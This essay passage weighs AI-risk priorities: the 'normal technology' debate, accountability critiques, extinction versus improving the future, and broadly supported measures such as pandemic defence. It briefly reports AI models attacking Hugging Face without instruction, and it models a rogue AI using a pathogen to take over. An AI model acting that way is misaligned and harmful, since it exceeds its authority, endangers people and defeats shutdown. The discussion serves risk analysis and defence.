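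The break-ins of 2026 are also mixed evidence. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which is not what people expect of a tool. But Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, as an advocate of resilience would hope, and OpenAI responded with better monitoring. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents now carry out long tasks, but it is debatable whether they pass that test.

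*AI is not normal technology*, a reply written a year after the essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people can want something to be true and be right about it. A reader can also be mostly convinced and still worry. Suppose she gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view a 70 per cent chance of being right, and thinks catastrophe is 25 per cent likely if they are wrong. Her overall estimate is

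0.3 × 25% = 7.5%,

which is higher than the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. At 90 per cent confidence it would still be 2.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such sums, because they think nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to base policy on them. But for someone who accepts the sums, their essay is a better argument against a halt, which has large costs if they are right, than against alignment research, which has small ones.

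### Present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, wants attention to move from AGI to accountability. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how people argue for putting those risks first. They argue that if everyone treats AGI as inevitable, the only question left is how to align it, and citizens no longer get to ask which AI systems they want. They add that if the argument counts endless future generations, even a 1 per cent risk to them outweighs any present injustice, and that the calculation omits dignity and justice because people can't easily put a number on them.

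Loi and colleagues also argue that such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy and so make governments less able to cooperate against any large threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but admit that their suspicion of bias in the calculations needs empirical research.

Some of these objections don't apply to everyone who worries about AGI. People campaigning for a halt don't think AGI is inevitable. Some estimates count only people now alive, so they don't depend on endless future generations. Someone who dislikes adding up benefits could still object, on grounds of rights, to a company exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent.

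Loi and colleagues also think that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it threatens neither their present business nor their investors. This argument has been less convincing since members of Congress proposed banning superintelligence and imprisoning violators, although investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying its next model.

Whether attention to AGI displaces attention to present harms is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on people's opinions, but Loi and colleagues fear that attention to AGI also displaces money and political time. They note that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety, a figure from a 2023 post on LessWrong. The figure does not show what the money would otherwise have paid for. If it would have gone to the funder's other causes, such as global health, work on algorithmic discrimination lost no funding.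 A better test would track the budgets of many foundations and the agendas of parliamentary committees as interest in AGI rose.

Lawmakers can address both the present harms of AI and the risks from more powerful systems. The European Union's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants as well as the most powerful general-purpose models. Incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers can help expose biased or dangerous systems.

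AlgorithmWatch does have the advantage of learning sooner whether its work is useful. Before regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, it tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation and found that they often failed to recognise regional candidates. A company can fix such a fault, and anyone can check that it has. People trying to prevent an AI takeover seldom get such clear evidence of whether their work is useful.

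### Preventing extinction or improving the future

A person can care most about the distant future and still think preventing extinction is the wrong aim. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum asked its readers whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by making the futures in which we survive more valuable. *Discussion Thread* defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, which would include AI systems with minds of their own.

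On this definition, an AI that killed every human might not cause extinction, because the AI would survive. One participant therefore counted nearly all work against AI risk as improving the future, while another found the definition so odd that he ignored it. The same confusion affects estimates of the risk. In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction this century at much less than 1 per cent, and MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who doubts that AI successors would matter morally, put the risk at about 90 per cent unless there is a global moratorium.

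MacAskill's main argument for working to improve the future is that hardly anyone else will do it. At the official value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its whole population would be worth over $1 trillion to the United States. He expects governments to act on at least some of that incentive once a danger is obvious. But he sees almost no such demand for making good use of resources outside the solar system. He answers the objection that nobody knows how to do such work by saying that he once thought the same about preventing AI takeover and was wrong.

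There may also be more to gain from improving the future that follows if people avoid an AI takeover than from making a takeover less likely. In the earlier formula, the expected value of the future is p × v, where p is the chance of avoiding a takeover and v is the value of the future if people do. If p is 75 per cent, removing the risk of takeover would raise the expected value by a third. If v is 0.044, as MacAskill estimated for the 2027 scenario, raising it to 1 would multiply the expected value by about 23. But nobody knows how to achieve more than a small part of that increase, and raising v by 1.3 per cent is worth only as much as cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point.

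The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions tend to wear off. Improving values and institutions matters for the very long run only if something soon fixes them in place. MacAskill thinks this kind of lock-in is more likely this century than extinction, for instance because rulers could use AGI to enforce their institutions forever. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

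In the same discussion, MacAskill described a large, peaceful and prosperous society that never leaves the solar system and dies out in five billion years. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value, because about 10²² stars are within reach. He finds it hard to believe that the fraction is so small. But if such a society is already close to the best possible, v is much higher than he estimated, and survival becomes the main priority again.

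Tyler John, another participant, called attempts to change the long-run future roughly a power grab by people with particular values. Preventing extinction at least leaves later generations free to disagree. Most of the alternatives, such as deciding how to treat digital minds or stopping a small group from seizing power, would also require dealing with advanced AI. The debate is therefore mostly about what to do about AGI, and it gives little reason to work on something else.

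### Measures that help on many views

One response to this disagreement is to look for measures that people with different views can support. Todd chose his eleven priorities this way, looking for actions that help, or at least do little harm, according to many perspectives, and then preferring the neglected ones. The table lists his priorities in the left-hand column and assesses them by his test in the other two.

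| Priority | Use if AGI never comes | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up alignment and control research | More reliable products | Better products pay for faster progress |
| Test models and track computing power | Evidence about present faults | A passed test gives false confidence |
| Agree red lines and build an off-switch | Quick shutdown of faulty systems | A government misuses the switch |
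| Prepare for a slowdown | Contact between American and Chinese researchers | A slowdown delays medical advances |
| Keep power balanced | Less monopoly | More competitors join the race |
| Secure AI companies against theft | Protection from ordinary crime | A reckless leader keeps its lead |
| Defend against pandemics | Less natural disease | Researchers reveal new ways to cause harm |
| Prepare for digital minds and space settlement | Very little | Early rules fix mistakes in place |
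| Use AI for the other priorities | Cheaper research | People rely on systems they can't check |
| Inform and train people | Better-informed officials | Recruits go to work on capabilities |
| Improve the list | Better use of money | Debate uses up time |

Several priorities don't easily pass the test. Todd suggests that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea might help balance power by building up data centres or even a frontier company of their own. Anyone worried about racing would dislike that. He also wants a treaty in which countries share the benefits of AI and promise not to rush ahead of one another, but a government that expects to win has little reason to sign.

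A measure with wide agreement can also have a lower expected value than a contested one. Suppose that three views of AI are equally likely to be correct. One measure does 2 units of good whichever view is correct, for an expected value of 2. A second does 12 units of good if one view is correct and 1 unit of harm if either of the others is, for an expected value of 3.3. But this calculation leaves out the money and effort that people who hold the other two views may spend on blocking the second measure. Todd wants to avoid such contests.

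Pandemic defence does best on his test. He fears deliberate attacks, but also that a government might build a deadly virus as a deterrent or that a laboratory might release one by accident. He proposes four measures, each with gaps.

| Measure | Protects against | Gives little protection against |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing wastewater | Spreading germs, including unknown ones | Poisons and other agents that don't spread |
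| Stockpiled protective equipment | Airborne germs of almost any kind | Contaminated food and water |
| Ultraviolet light and filtered air | Airborne spread inside buildings | Spread outdoors, by touch or by insects |
| Fast mRNA vaccines | The return of a virus already identified | The first weeks of an outbreak |

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak in wastewater when one person in 10,000 has the disease, instead of one in 100, gives almost 20 more days of warning.

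Equipment and clean air then slow the spread. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others, that protective equipment cuts transmission by 40 per cent, and that clean air halves it. Together they reduce the number to

3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Because each infected person would then infect fewer than one other on average, the outbreak shrinks. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 infected people would cause about 350 new infections in the tenth round. With clean air alone, each person would infect 1.5 others, and there would be about 58,000 new infections in that round. Half-measures can therefore achieve much less than half as much. Todd would give essential workers the equipment first, to keep food, water and electricity supplied while the outbreak dies down and companies make a vaccine.

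Mirror life, which Todd also fears, would defeat part of this plan. It would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, though nobody has made one. Ordinary sequencing machines couldn't read its DNA, and an mRNA vaccine couldn't reproduce its proteins. Masks and filters would still stop it from travelling through the air, because they block particles by size, whatever their chemistry.

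Narayanan and Kapoor could support these measures as a form of resilience. DiGiovanni's doubts about the distant future apply to the measures too, but their value doesn't depend on that future.

Pandemic defences would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much less than the risk from pandemics that people cause. Suppose that the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, that the AI would rely on a pathogen in 30 per cent of those cases, and that good defences would defeat half of those attacks. The defences would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points if the AI then gave up, but by only 0.3 points if it succeeded by other means in 80 per cent of the cases where its pathogen failed. A reduction of 0.3 points is still 3,000 microdooms. But Ord estimates that engineered pandemics carry a 3 per cent existential risk this century, and defences that halved that risk would lower it by 1.5 points, five times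 as much.

Pandemic defence would be most useful against an early rogue AI with few other weapons. If the workers who run power stations and communications stayed healthy, people would have longer to find the AI and shut it down, and it would have less to threaten them with. An AI that already controlled armies or factories wouldn't need a virus, so preventing that kind of takeover would still require alignment, control or a halt to AI development.
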